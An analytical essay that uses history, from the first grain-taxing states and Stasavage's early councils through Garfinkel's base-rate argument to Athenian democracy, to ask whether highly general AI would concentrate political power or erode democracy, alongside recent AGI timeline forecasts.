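# What the long history of technology suggests about AI, democracy and who governs

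## The question, and how history is used to answer it

Writers who try to predict the political effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often argue from history. Farming, factories, mass armies, oil and the printing press all changed how people worked, fought or learned, and historians have linked each of them to changes in who held power. These writers ask who will make the decisions that bind everyone if machines come to do most of the work people do now, and whether the past gives any good reason to expect one answer over another.

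That question contains two different worries. One is that people might lose the vote, or keep a vote that no longer counts for much, because their rulers have stopped needing them. The other is that voters and their representatives might hand decisions to AI systems, much as many countries have handed interest rates to central banks. Delegation means giving a decision to a body, rule or machine that voters do not directly control, and a country can delegate many decisions while its elections remain fair.

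A democracy is a regime in which a large share of the governed choose the most important office-holders, directly or indirectly, in elections with a fair count. "A large share" is deliberately loose, because requiring universal suffrage would exclude nearly every regime before the twentieth century. The excluded regimes would include those in which the franchise (the right to vote, and the set of people who hold it) was growing fast, which are some of the most important cases.

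Highly general AI is AI that can do most tasks people do, at least as well and as cheaply. Full automation is a state of the economy in which human labour has lost nearly all its market value because machines do the work better or more cheaply. Highly general AI could exist for years without full automation, since firms take time to reorganise, laws may reserve some jobs for people, and much work requires a body. The distinction matters because many of the gloomier political arguments depend on full automation, or something close to it. These arguments are about leverage, meaning what people can withhold from rulers to win concessions, such as work, taxes, military service or obedience. People who can still earn a wage have some leverage left.

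### How much of the world is democratic

The world had 87 democracies and 92 autocracies at the end of 2025, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem builds its data from the judgements of more than 4,200 scholars and other country experts. Its standard for democracy is stricter than the definition above because it also requires universal suffrage and adequate freedom of speech and association. V-Dem sorts regimes into four types.

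| Regime type | What marks it | Countries | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but too little freedom or fairness | 57 | 46% |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections | 56 | 19% |
| Liberal democracy | The same, with courts and a legislature that constrain the executive | 31 | 7% |

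About three people in four live under autocracy. The number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95, because 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could put them on either side. The share of people living in liberal democracies fell sharply in 2025, largely because the United States dropped out of that category for the first time in over fifty years.

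The trend depends a good deal on whether one counts countries or people. The number of democracies has fallen only slightly, from a peak of 95 in 2016 to 87. Over the same years, and using the same classification, Our World in Data reports that the number of people living in democracies fell from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion. India, with 1.4 billion people, accounts for most of that drop. The average country is now about as democratic as it was in 1995, while the average person lives under a level of democracy last seen in 1978. Nord and colleagues prefer to count people, arguing that democracy is rule by people and that a gain in the Seychelles does not make up for a loss in India. That seems right for describing how people live, but less obviously right for studying how often regimes change, where each country is one case.

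### Three ways to forecast from the past

The simplest way to use history is to count outcomes. A forecaster picks a set of past cases to compare with the new one (the reference class) and finds how often the outcome occurred among them (the base rate). Forecasting this way, without a theory of the particular case, is called taking the outside view. For example, according to Nord and colleagues, 70% of autocracies that start an episode of democratisation succeed, so the first guess for an autocracy that has begun to open up is a 70% chance of becoming a democracy.

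V-Dem records an episode only once a country's yearly improvements have added up to more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This leaves out openings that failed before reaching that threshold, so the 70% figure overstates the chances of a country where the first protests have only just won a concession.

The forecast also depends on the period chosen. The world had 36 democracies in 1975 and has gained about one a year on average since then, but since 2016 it has lost nearly one a year. Both figures come from the same dataset, yet extending them into the future gives opposite forecasts. More seriously, no case in the data had machines that could do most human work. If past outcomes depended on conditions that AI would change, their frequency may be a poor guide to what comes next, and we cannot tell whether it is by counting alone.

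A second approach is therefore to look for what caused a past change and ask whether AI would remove that cause. Wages in the Industrial Revolution are one example. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, writes that output per worker rose in the early decades while real wages stagnated, and that pay began to rise in line with productivity only after the middle of the nineteenth century. Drawing on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, he explains this by two forces. Machines push people out of tasks, as mechanised weaving did to the hand-loom weavers of Manchester, many of whom worked eighteen-hour days for collapsing pay. But new technology also creates tasks that people do better than machines, and this brought work for engineers, technicians and telephone operators. This second force grew stronger later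 in the century and drove wages up.

If highly general AI could take on each new task as soon as it appeared, it would keep displacing workers and no new work would arrive for people. Wages eventually caught up last time because such work did arrive, so that recovery would be no reason to expect another. Kishtainy doubts that this is close. He cites tests by the economist William Nordhaus suggesting that most of the conditions for a runaway machine economy are far from met, and he points out how much of the economy is physical work, like cutting hair or soothing a crying toddler.

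The same reasoning applies to politics. Suppose that elites, the people who hold political power or most of the wealth before a change of regime, once extended the vote because they needed workers and soldiers who could refuse to cooperate. Full automation would remove that need, and with it the reason for the concession. This argument could be wrong in at least two ways. The historian may have picked the wrong cause, which is easy to do when there are few cases and many things were changing at once. An institution may also outlast the conditions that produced it. The British monarchy has long outlived the feudal order, but with hardly any of its former power, and the vote could perhaps survive in a similarly weakened form.

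A third approach is to compare AI to a single past episode and use what followed as a guide. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, makes three such comparisons. He likens AI to nuclear technology, because its failures could be global and irreversible; to the Industrial Revolution, because it raises productivity and reorganises work; and to the run of inventions from the personal computer to the mobile phone, which it may continue. He recommends audits, containment and export controls based on the nuclear comparison, and retraining, wage insurance and competition policy based on the industrial one. Based on the computing comparison, he expects many people to use AI while a few firms produce it.

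The choice of historical episode therefore matters a great deal, including outside academia. RAND, an American policy research organisation, observes that people already use analogies for AI to justify proposed ways of governing it.

Makrehchi's more ambitious claim is that societies eventually absorbed every past upheaval into new norms and institutions. His list runs from writing and the printing press through the Black Death to nuclear weapons and the internet. It includes the Columbian Exchange, the movement of crops, animals, people and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492. He allows a small risk that AI will break this pattern. But the pattern is reassuring only if one overlooks what happened to particular societies. The Aztec and Inca empires fell during the Columbian Exchange, and other states absorbed the change. Democracy also requires that the governed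 have a say, and a society can bring a change fully under control without giving most of them one.

### Ordinary precedents and larger ones

Ben Garfinkel (2023) considers how big a historical precedent to look for in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology, one used across most of the economy, like electricity or the digital computer. Such technologies typically lead to broad economic, military and political change, but very gradually and unevenly over time, because various frictions and barriers hold back their effects.

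Steam illustrates the delay. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, but the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whom Kishtainy cites, found that steam's gains came only after 1830, because the sectors that first used it were a small fraction of the economy. But information technology raised productivity faster than early steam did, and Kishtainy thinks that if AI follows that example, its effects may come sooner than those of older technologies.

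Garfinkel's second step is conditional. If AI ultimately supplants human labour in most domains, he expects a period of unusually profound change, for which electricity is too small a comparison. The closest analogues would then be the Neolithic Revolution, the turn from foraging to farming that began roughly twelve thousand years ago, and the Industrial Revolution. (In a separate essay, on whether democracy is a fad, he takes the outside view across some five thousand years of government.)

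Two cases are very few to generalize from, and their political outcomes differed. The first states, in which a few people ruled a great many, arose in farming societies, whereas the mass franchise came with industry. Garfinkel's comparison therefore suggests how large the change might be, but not whether it would concentrate political power or spread it. It is also unclear how far the lesson about slowness applies to his larger case. Farming and industry spread only as fast as people could learn, move and build, and that limit might loosen if machines did much of the learning and building.

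Opinion is divided over how large a historical precedent fits AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. They therefore considered an impact on one of the two larger scales as likely as one on the scale of electricity.

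### When highly general AI might arrive

The forecast dates are even further apart. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the median expert forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) for 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

Both years assume that more than half of the institute's panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying this by the 50% conditional chance for 2050 gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and moves the even-odds date to somewhere between 2050 and 2065. These figures are only a rough guide because they combine two medians.

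The definition is also demanding. The system must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that beat almost everyone at most desk jobs but failed at a handful would not qualify, although it would surely disrupt the labour market. The definition does not require robots, so AGI in this sense could arrive well before full automation.

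The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, expects something comparable far sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They all think 2027 will probably bring a "superhuman AI researcher", which roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

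Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and such a wide range is weak support for so precise a year.

The two groups' dates differ partly because the groups asked different questions. The AI Futures dates assume that nobody deliberately slows development. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in August that the group forecasts what happens if progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute's question did not include that assumption, but this difference probably explains only a fraction of the two-decade gap.

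The early dates also change. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with eighteen months of results. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, while AI experts came closer but still expected it to be slower than it was. The 2026 survey contains a small example. Its experts expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

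The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people now overestimate AI's progress. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that, in messy, real work, AI can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's benchmark or the AI Futures scenarios suggest, and that the gap is widening. Evidence from real work is more relevant to the political question than test scores are, because labour loses its market value only when machines do paid work well. But his data cover only a few months of use at two companies, and the forecasters in Todd's comparison who expected slow progress were mostly wrong.

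## The first states, and the argument from five thousand years of rule

Farming, the older of the two large precedents in Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021), left most people politically worse off. Foragers were spread thinly and could store little food, which made it nearly impossible to build a state. In several parts of the world, states appeared some time after people settled down to farm, and inequality, hierarchy and slavery grew with them. Garfinkel takes this as evidence that economic change can drive political change without making people freer.

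Scholars disagree about how farming gave rise to rulers, and their disagreement bears on AI. If rulers arose because farming produced more food, then a technology that made the world much richer might also concentrate power. If they arose because farming made food easier to find and confiscate, then how much wealth AI creates matters less than how much it helps governments see what people have and take it.

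### Grain and the tax collector

The conventional explanation for the first states, which goes back to Adam Smith, is that farmers grew more than they needed to eat. The surplus fed people who did not farm, some of whom became rulers, officials and soldiers. *The Origin of the State* (Mayshar, Moav and Pascali, 2021) argues that this gets the order wrong. Foragers also became more productive as their hunting techniques improved, but their population grew and left them without a surplus. The shift to farming took several thousand years, slowly enough for population growth to absorb the gains in the same way.

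They argue that the kind of food was what mattered. Cereals ripen in one season, so farmers have to store the harvest to live on it for the rest of the year. Stored grain keeps well, packs a lot of energy into a small space, and is easy for a tax collector to find. Farmers can dig up cassava, a starchy root, all year round, and it rots soon afterwards. Roots and tubers are also about 70% water, which makes them heavy to carry to a distant capital. A society could grow plenty of cassava and still have very little that a would-be ruler could take. They quote the political scientist James Scott, who observed that virtually all classical states lived on grain and that there is no record of cassava, yam or sweet potato states.

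On this account, taxation can come before any surplus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 farmers in a valley grow 100 rations of grain a year and eat all of them. A warlord starts to take 16 rations every year. The remaining 84 cannot feed everyone, so the population shrinks, but each remaining farmer has more land and grows more. If 64 farmers can grow 80 rations, the population can settle at that level, with the farmers eating 64 and the warlord keeping the surplus of 16 that his tax created.

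Stored grain attracts bandits as well as warlords, so farmers who depend on it need protection, which a tax on the grain can fund. In a formal model by Mayshar and colleagues, the ruler is entirely selfish, but farmers are still better off than under anarchy because the ruler, unlike bandits, can commit to a tax rate. In the model, a state can exist only where cereals are sufficiently more productive than tubers. Where tubers are nearly as productive, farmers grow them instead and leave little to tax.

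To test the idea, the three economists began with 1,248 societies in the *Ethnographic Atlas*, a database compiled by the anthropologist George Murdock. It records each society's political hierarchy on a five-step scale, from no authority above the local community up to a large state. Rulers may order their subjects to grow grain, so comparing grain growers with everyone else would not show whether grain led to hierarchy or the reverse. The economists therefore used climate data to calculate how many more calories cereals could yield than roots and tubers in each place. Because rulers don't control the climate, the economists could then test whether societies had more hierarchy where the climate favoured grain.

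Growing cereals as the main crop raised a society's hierarchy by slightly more than one level, equivalent to moving from a large chiefdom to a state. Land productivity had no significant effect once the economists accounted for cereals, and societies that lived on roots or tubers were about as hierarchical as societies that did not farm.

Most of these observations date from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, long after the first states. Mayshar and colleagues therefore also looked at the territories of 159 present-day countries at fifty-year intervals. The Columbian Exchange was a natural experiment because it introduced new crops that changed what each region could grow. Hierarchy increased where the new crops raised the advantage of cereals over tubers, but not where they only made land more productive. The researchers also sorted about 4,100 archaeological sites by whether they came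 before or after the local start of farming. The later sites showed more traces of complex hierarchy only in areas where farming probably began with cereals.

This is good evidence that the crop mattered, but weaker evidence that taxation was the reason. The test of tax burdens covers just 56 societies, and the effect loses statistical significance in one version that compares societies within the same continent. Grain could also have produced leaders because somebody had to run the communal granary, or because it encouraged trade and traders needed law and order. Mayshar and colleagues accept that their tests do not rule out these explanations. The two theories are also hard to separate statistically, because land with a large advantage for cereals is usually productive in general (the correlation between the two measures is just under 0.8).

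A different method gives partial support. *State formation across cultures and the role of grain, intensive agriculture, taxation* (Opie and Atkinson, 2025) places 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and estimates the order in which traits appeared. Intensive agriculture was as likely to have resulted from states as to have caused them, which poses a problem for the surplus theory. Grain most likely came before states, and it predicted the later appearance of taxation. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes, presumably because officials needed to record who had paid. Opie and Atkinson warn that some results rest on small samples and that their model's assumptions limit any claim about causes.

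David Schönholzer and Pieter François, however, find that crop type did not determine where states arose, according to Alice Evans's discussion of their paper in *The Origins of States*. They find that states emerged faster and more often in rich environments that people could not easily leave. For example, a farmer on a fertile strip between deserts has a lot to lose by leaving.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a ruler needs something to take and people who cannot escape with it. Abundance alone is not enough to create a ruler in either account. That is some reason to doubt that AI would concentrate power simply by making an economy much larger, and more reason to ask who could seize what it produces.

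### Rulers who had to ask

Even where rulers emerged, many had to bargain with their subjects. David Stasavage, a political scientist at New York University, calls this arrangement early democracy, in which a ruler governs jointly with a council or assembly whose members are independent of him. Some councils involved much of the population and others only the leading families, and the ruler might inherit his position. Most early democracies would therefore not count as democracies in the sense used here, but they did limit what a ruler could do.

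Stasavage's explanation in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020) is mainly about information. A ruler may want a share of the harvest but be unable to tell how big it is. If he guesses too low, he loses revenue, and if he guesses too high, people refuse to comply. As Democracy Digest relays the argument from *The Economist*, he does better to ask people how much they grew and to listen to their demands in return. A review for the Cato Institute describes two other constraints. A ruler without officials struggles to collect taxes even when he knows what people owe, and he cannot push his subjects very hard if they can move out of his reach.

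In *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), a Democracy Paradox podcast interview that uses the Huron people of North America as an example, Stasavage said that early democracy seems to have arisen independently in many different societies. He takes this to mean that it comes naturally to people and did not have to spread from a single origin.

Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) tested the information argument in *Origins of Early Democracy*, using a standard sample of societies for anthropological comparison. Councils were more likely where the quality of farmland varied a lot over short distances, so that a ruler could not judge one family's harvest from its neighbour's. They also found signs that a bureaucracy could replace a council, since a ruler whose officials measure the fields has less need to consult one. Both results are correlations, and uneven farmland may affect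 politics in other ways, for instance by keeping settlements small.

The argument fits reasonably well with the cereal theory. Grain gave rulers something to take, but they still had to know how much there was. A ruler of grain farmers on uneven soil could therefore still need a council.

According to Stasavage, early democracy declined as societies grew larger, rulers found new ways to monitor production, and people ran out of new land to move to. Writing, maps and better measurement helped officials assess what a farmer owed. More productive farming packed people closer together, where officials could watch them more easily. Even a society with strong councils could lose them if it conquered a kingdom and began to rule through that kingdom's bureaucracy.

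Whether bureaucracy or assemblies came first made a great difference. In China a capable bureaucracy developed early, and rulers could govern without consent. Rulers in medieval Europe had no such bureaucracy and had to negotiate, so assemblies already existed by the time stronger states developed there.

### If a government could see nearly everything

AI could give a government the knowledge that early rulers lacked. Software that reads every invoice, bank transfer and satellite image could estimate what each person earns without asking anyone. It could also ease the other two constraints by automatically collecting what people owe and tracking those who try to move themselves or their money abroad. If early rulers shared power because they lacked this knowledge, AI would give rulers less reason to share it.

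The philosopher Mathias Risse has applied Stasavage's account to AI. Autocracies govern without consent, he writes, and the ones that last make up for this with a competent bureaucracy. Technology that improves the bureaucracy therefore makes autocracy more viable. His main example is China, where AI already plays a large part in monitoring citizens. He also cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who thinks democracies outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because concentrating information in one place was inefficient, and that AI might change this.

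Risse nevertheless does not think established democracies are in imminent danger. A country that already has strong democratic institutions can use a new technology to run them better, whereas a country where autocracy is a real possibility may use the same technology to do without them. He compares AI to roads and public transport, which planners can lay out to connect people or to cut some of them off. He thinks AI is less like atomic energy, which tends to require a powerful industrial and military elite however people organize it.

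He also points out that large democracies have an information problem of their own, because citizens are far from the government and know little about it. In the early American republic, the problem was so severe that one historian described government as quarantined from society. Better postal services and newspapers helped close the gap, and Risse thinks AI might do something similar. AI could therefore help citizens see more of their government, or help the government see more of them, though the government has much more control over which happens.

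Stasavage's mechanism is hard to apply to the present. Tax authorities in rich democracies already know most of what their citizens earn, because employers and banks report it, so governments do not need an assembly to tell them. If democracy still depended on the state's ignorance, it should have weakened most in the countries with the best tax offices, but these include many of the most secure democracies. Either democratic institutions can outlast the ignorance that helped to produce them, or other kinds of leverage have replaced it.

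The information argument is therefore a poor basis for predicting that AI will end well-established democracies. It is more worrying for countries that are not yet democratic, where a government that knows everyone's income and can find every organiser has little need to start negotiating. AI could also let a government predict who was about to strike or protest, which would weaken people's leverage in a way that no tax office can.

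### Democracy as a two-hundred-year trend

Garfinkel asks how long democracy is likely to last, and takes the outside view in half of the essay. States have existed for about five thousand years. Dictatorship was the standard form for nearly all of that time, beginning perhaps with Uruk in Mesopotamia, where many scholars believe a small class of priests ruled. Democracy became common only in roughly the past two hundred years, with a major reversal in the middle. Garfinkel writes that no sensible person living a thousand years ago would have predicted this.

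Two centuries is a short time for a social trend, and Garfinkel gives examples of others that ended after about that long. Greek democracy faded after a few centuries. Witch-hunting grew rapidly in Europe early in the sixteenth century, killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people, and had nearly vanished by the early eighteenth. Other trends have lasted much longer. Egyptians mummified their dead for about three thousand years before the practice ended. Christianity and Islam have remained strong for well over a thousand years, and the rise of the state shows no sign of reversing.

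In a footnote, Garfinkel gave "something like a 4-in-5 chance" that the share of people living under proper democracy would be substantially lower in a thousand years than it was when he wrote, in 2021. The estimate assumes that individual people still more or less exist then, number at least a million, and largely govern themselves. He put the 2021 share between 10% and 50%, depending on what counts as proper democracy.

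The estimate leaves out futures in which humanity has died out or AI systems make the political decisions. It also doesn't cover the next few decades, and democracy could decline substantially without disappearing. Garfinkel later added a note saying that 4-in-5 now felt too high, partly because of points readers had raised, and that he would give 65%, which he called "mostly made-up". His main reason for the estimate was that democracy has been rare in history. The other half of the essay is a separate argument about how automation would change the incentives of elites.

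### What a simple rule gives

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for guessing how long something will last from its age alone. The rule assumes that an observer comes across the thing at a random moment in its lifetime, so the fraction of the lifetime that has already passed is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Something *t* years old will last at least *T* more years only if that fraction is no larger than *t*/(*t* + *T*), and the probability of this is also *t*/(*t* + *T*).

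For democracy, *t* is 200. Under this rule, its chance of lasting another thousand years is 200/(200 + 1,000), or about 17%. Its chance of lasting another 200 years is 50%, and its chance of lasting another 50 is 80%.

A 1-in-6 chance of lasting looks close to Garfinkel's original estimate, but he did not use Gott's rule, and he asked a somewhat different question. The rule concerns whether a trend continues without a break, while Garfinkel asks about a particular date. Democracy could collapse in 2300, recover in 2600 and be thriving on that date.

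The answer also depends heavily on what one chooses to count as the trend.

| What has lasted | Years so far | Chance of another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| A world at least as democratic as today's, judged by the average country | 30 | 3% |
| Votes for women in national elections, starting with New Zealand in 1893 | 133 | 12% |
| The modern rise of democracy | 200 | 17% |
| Rule shared with councils, if it is as old as the state | 5,000 | 83% |
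| Autocratic states | 5,000 | 83% |

The top row comes closest to Garfinkel's question, since he asked whether democracy would be less common than it is now. That row uses the finding of Nord and colleagues that the average country is about as democratic as it was in 1995. The predictions in the bottom two rows can both come true, because councils and autocrats have coexisted for a very long time. The rule itself doesn't determine which row to use.

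Its central assumption, that we are asking at a random moment in democracy's history, is also doubtful, because people tend to ask how long democracy will last when it seems to be in trouble. Garfinkel also suggests that lasting two centuries may mean more now than it used to. A trend that survived the Industrial Revolution and two world wars has come through more change than one that lasted two quiet centuries in the Bronze Age. But if change in the coming centuries is at least as fast, democracy will also face more threats to its survival. He thinks these two considerations might cancel out.

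The blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* looks at individual countries instead. It found that new democracies had about a 25% chance of becoming dictatorships within ten years, whereas every democracy that had reached age 50 was still a democracy ten years later. According to the post, breakdowns tend to cluster in time and place, so the data contain fewer independent cases than there appear to be.

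This is encouraging for the next decade, but we can infer little from it about the next thousand years. If an old democracy had a 0.7% chance of breaking down each year, it would have about a 93% chance of surviving a decade, and a modest sample might easily contain no failures. Its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about one in a thousand. For an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to be about 0.07%. There are far too few old democracies for us to tell these two rates apart.

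*Why Democracies Survive*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, reports that democracies that backslide have survived more often than they have broken down. It credits their survival to economic and institutional defences, and argues that the oldest democracies are unlikely to become autocracies unless material conditions allow it. This is a good reason not to panic over a bad decade, but it is least reassuring about full automation, which would change material conditions more than anything in the essay's data.

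### How strong is the case that democracy is a passing trend?

When Garfinkel posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter pointed out that it relied on two base rates. Garfinkel had shown that few societies in history were democracies, but he had offered only a handful of examples to support his claim that trends lasting centuries often reverse. "Often" could mean 5% of a very large number of trends, the commenter wrote, and some trends that lasted a couple of centuries went on for much longer. The commenter thought it wiser to stay nearer to 50% until somebody counted, and suggested building a database of social, moral, economic and political trends. One person, the commenter thought, could make a useful first attempt in about a week.

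Garfinkel agreed that this would help and suggested that a researcher could start with a few well-documented times and places and record every trend that historians mention. For religion in the late Roman Empire, the list would include the rise of Christianity, which lasted, and the worship of the sun god Sol Invictus, which did not. He worried that short-lived trends might be missing from the record, especially for older periods. That may matter less than it seems, because the relevant count includes only trends that have already lasted two hundred years. Forgotten fads would not affect it, but forgotten trends that lasted three or four centuries would make persistence look more common than it was.

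Another commenter questioned starting with states. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued that before about twelve thousand years ago people lived in small groups where everyone took part in decisions and nobody dominated outside the family. If so, autocracy is a recent exception in human history. The commenter anticipated that Garfinkel might reply that foraging bands are too unlike modern countries to be a fair comparison, and observed that the same logic could exclude farming kingdoms and leave only industrialised states, where democracy has been common. Every way of narrowing the comparison therefore assumes some theory of what makes a society democratic.

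The picture of equal foragers is disputed. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki reviewed evidence from 34 world regions and found that foragers often lived in larger, more settled and more unequal groups than Boehm's account suggests. They think this variety goes back well over a hundred thousand years.

For most of the five thousand years that Garfinkel counts, the typical person may have lived outside any state, with neither a vote nor a king. *Crop cycles and hierarchy* (2022), drawing on Scott, suggests that most of humanity came under centralised government as late as the seventeenth century. A count of states therefore overstates how much of humanity lived under autocracy. This is not evidence that stateless life could have lasted, since states often conquered or exterminated the peoples outside them.

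The anthropologist David Graeber and the archaeologist David Wengrow made the broadest case for early political variety in *The Dawn of Everything* (2021). They argued that farming did not set societies on a single path towards kings, and that some early cities show little sign of kings. Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues have since tried to measure this variety in *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (2026). They scored 31 early societies, some at more than one date, giving 40 cases. Since many of these societies left no written constitution, the researchers relied partly on buildings and monuments. They asked whether the palace was more than five times the size of an ordinary house, whether there were open spaces where many people could gather, and whether public art glorified a ruling family.

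Power was not reliably more concentrated in larger populations, and Europe was not consistently more democratic than Asia or the Americas. Feinman told the Field Museum (2026) that some societies elsewhere were "equally democratic to Athens and Rome". Keith Kintigh, another of the researchers, told ASU News in *Deep history of democracy* (2026) that forms of government changed over time and did not always move towards autocracy.

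These findings weaken Garfinkel's argument less than they might appear to. The researchers chose societies they knew well and that had left enough evidence, so their sample shows that shared power was widespread but not what proportion of societies had it. A large plaza also doesn't prove that anyone who gathered there could vote. Garfinkel had acknowledged that early democracy was not extremely rare in the premodern world. His claim was about proper democracy, with counted votes and a broad franchise, and nothing in the study suggests that this was common before modern times. The study does undermine the idea that large societies naturally revert to autocracy.

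The best predictor of autocracy in the study was how rulers paid for their government. Those who drew on outside resources tended to rule more autocratically than those who depended on revenue from their own population. Feinman and colleagues cannot tell from 40 cases whether the outside resources or the autocracy came first, since an autocrat may also be better placed to seize a mine or a trade route. But the pattern is what Stasavage's theory would predict, and it suggests that a ruler's need for other people's cooperation is a better guide to democracy's prospects than democracy's age.

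## Greek democracy, the one earlier rise and fall

Democracy spread widely and then disappeared once before the modern era, in ancient Greece. Garfinkel uses it as an example of a political trend that ended after a few centuries, but why it ended matters as much as how long it lasted. If the Greeks stopped voting because they came to trust rulers who seemed to know better, modern voters might one day defer to machines in the same way. If foreign armies ended their democracy, the example is more about military power than about who makes the best decisions.

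### How Athens made decisions

Historians know far more about Athens than about any other Greek democracy. Athenian democracy began in 508/7 BC, when the reformer Cleisthenes weakened the nobility by sorting citizens into ten new tribes according to where they lived. It lasted, with two short breaks, until 322 BC.

Citizens decided on war, treaties and public spending in the assembly, an open-air meeting that could draw 6,000 people. Any citizen could speak, and those present voted directly on each issue. A council of 500 prepared the agenda. Its members, fifty from each tribe, got their seats by lottery and served for a year, and nobody could serve more than twice. Each year the city also drew a pool of 6,000 jurors aged thirty or over by lottery. It formed juries of 201, 401 or 501 from this pool, or of 1,500 and more for major political trials. There were no professional judges or lawyers.

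The Athenians made an exception for war and elected their generals every year, presumably because they did not want to leave command to chance. A successful general could win repeatedly. Pericles, the most famous of them, had so much influence by the 430s BC that the historian Thucydides considered Athens a democracy only in name.

Women, slaves and metics (resident foreigners) could not vote, so most residents had no part in the democracy. Stratfor's *The Disappointment of Democracy* (2016), a column from an American forecasting company, puts the population at 350,000, of whom about a third were slaves and about a sixth were free male citizens. That would make about 58,000 voters. Another common estimate is 30,000 voters in a population of 250,000.

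Athens is a borderline case under the definition used here because the franchise was narrow and a lottery filled most offices. It still belongs in the comparison because ordinary citizens made the most important decisions directly. Many of these citizens were poor, and barely one in ten could write his own name.

### How many Greek cities were democracies

According to the Wilson Center's *Democracy and the Management of Knowledge*, there were roughly 1,000 Greek city-states, but some information about the constitution survives for only about 200. Any estimate of the share that were democracies in a particular century is therefore based on a minority of cities, which is probably unrepresentative because large and powerful cities left more evidence.

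The general direction is clearer. During the sixth century BC, many cities moved power from aristocratic councils to broader assemblies of male citizens. In the fifth century they began to call this *dēmokratia*, "people power", and it spread quickly. Democracies survived outside Athens in the fourth century, at Rhodes for example, although Macedon increasingly threatened them. In the third century, more cities than ever described themselves as democracies, but historians disagree about what the word still meant. Carlsson's *Hellenistic Democracies* reports that the eastern Greek cities issued fewer decrees after about 150 BC and stopped issuing them towards the end of the first century BC.

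### Why it arose

*Democracy: The Least Bad Form of Government*, a 2015 Stratfor essay, offers one explanation based on what people believed about knowledge. Its author appears to be Ian Morris, a Stanford historian and archaeologist who had begun a column for the company that January. According to the essay, nearly all complex societies from about 3000 BC accepted that kings and priests knew what the gods wanted, so it made sense to obey them. Between about 750 and 500 BC, many Greeks stopped accepting this. If nobody knew enough to make all the big decisions, but everyone knew a little, then pooling opinions would produce the least bad answer, and it would be fair to give every citizen an equal say.

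This explanation fits the way the assembly worked, but it does not explain why cities with the same gods ended up with different governments. Sparta, for example, kept its kings. The Athenians also kept asking the gods for advice, and the oracle at Delphi chose the heroes after whom Cleisthenes named his tribes. This does not contradict the explanation, because an oracle that any city could consult gave no family a right to rule. But the lottery and the one-year terms seem designed as much to stop anyone from accumulating power as to collect what people knew. The essay also acknowledges that historians still debate why the Greeks rejected the old belief.

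A second explanation is military. Greek cities fought with heavy infantry, mostly farmers who bought their own armour, and leaders who needed these men in battle had reason to listen to them. Athens later depended on its fleet. A trireme, the standard warship, took 170 rowers, so 200 ships needed 34,000 men, many of them too poor to afford armour. An anonymous Athenian who disliked democracy conceded in the fifth century BC that it was fair for the poor to have the upper hand, because they rowed the ships that made the city powerful.

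Athens built its large fleet in the 480s BC, more than twenty years after Cleisthenes' reforms, so rowers cannot explain how the democracy began. They may explain why it became more radical in the late 460s, when reformers stripped the Areopagus, an old aristocratic council, of most of its powers. Heavy infantry came early enough to help explain the democracy's beginning, but Sparta had the best in Greece and never became a democracy.

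Trade and relative equality may have helped too. Traders and craftsmen earned money that no noble landlord controlled, and where fortunes are similar, the rich have less to fear from the votes of the poor. Between 508 and 431 BC, the population of Athens nearly doubled and living standards rose by about 50%, according to Stratfor's 2016 column. But this growth came after Cleisthenes' reforms. The Wilson Center reports that over 300 years of Athenian history, political participation increased before the city's military and economic effectiveness did. Prosperity therefore looks more like a result of democracy than its cause, though the evidence comes from a single city. Equality before 508 BC could still have mattered, but it cannot have been very great, because early in the sixth century leading Athenians had to appoint a lawgiver, Solon, to reconcile the rich and the poor.

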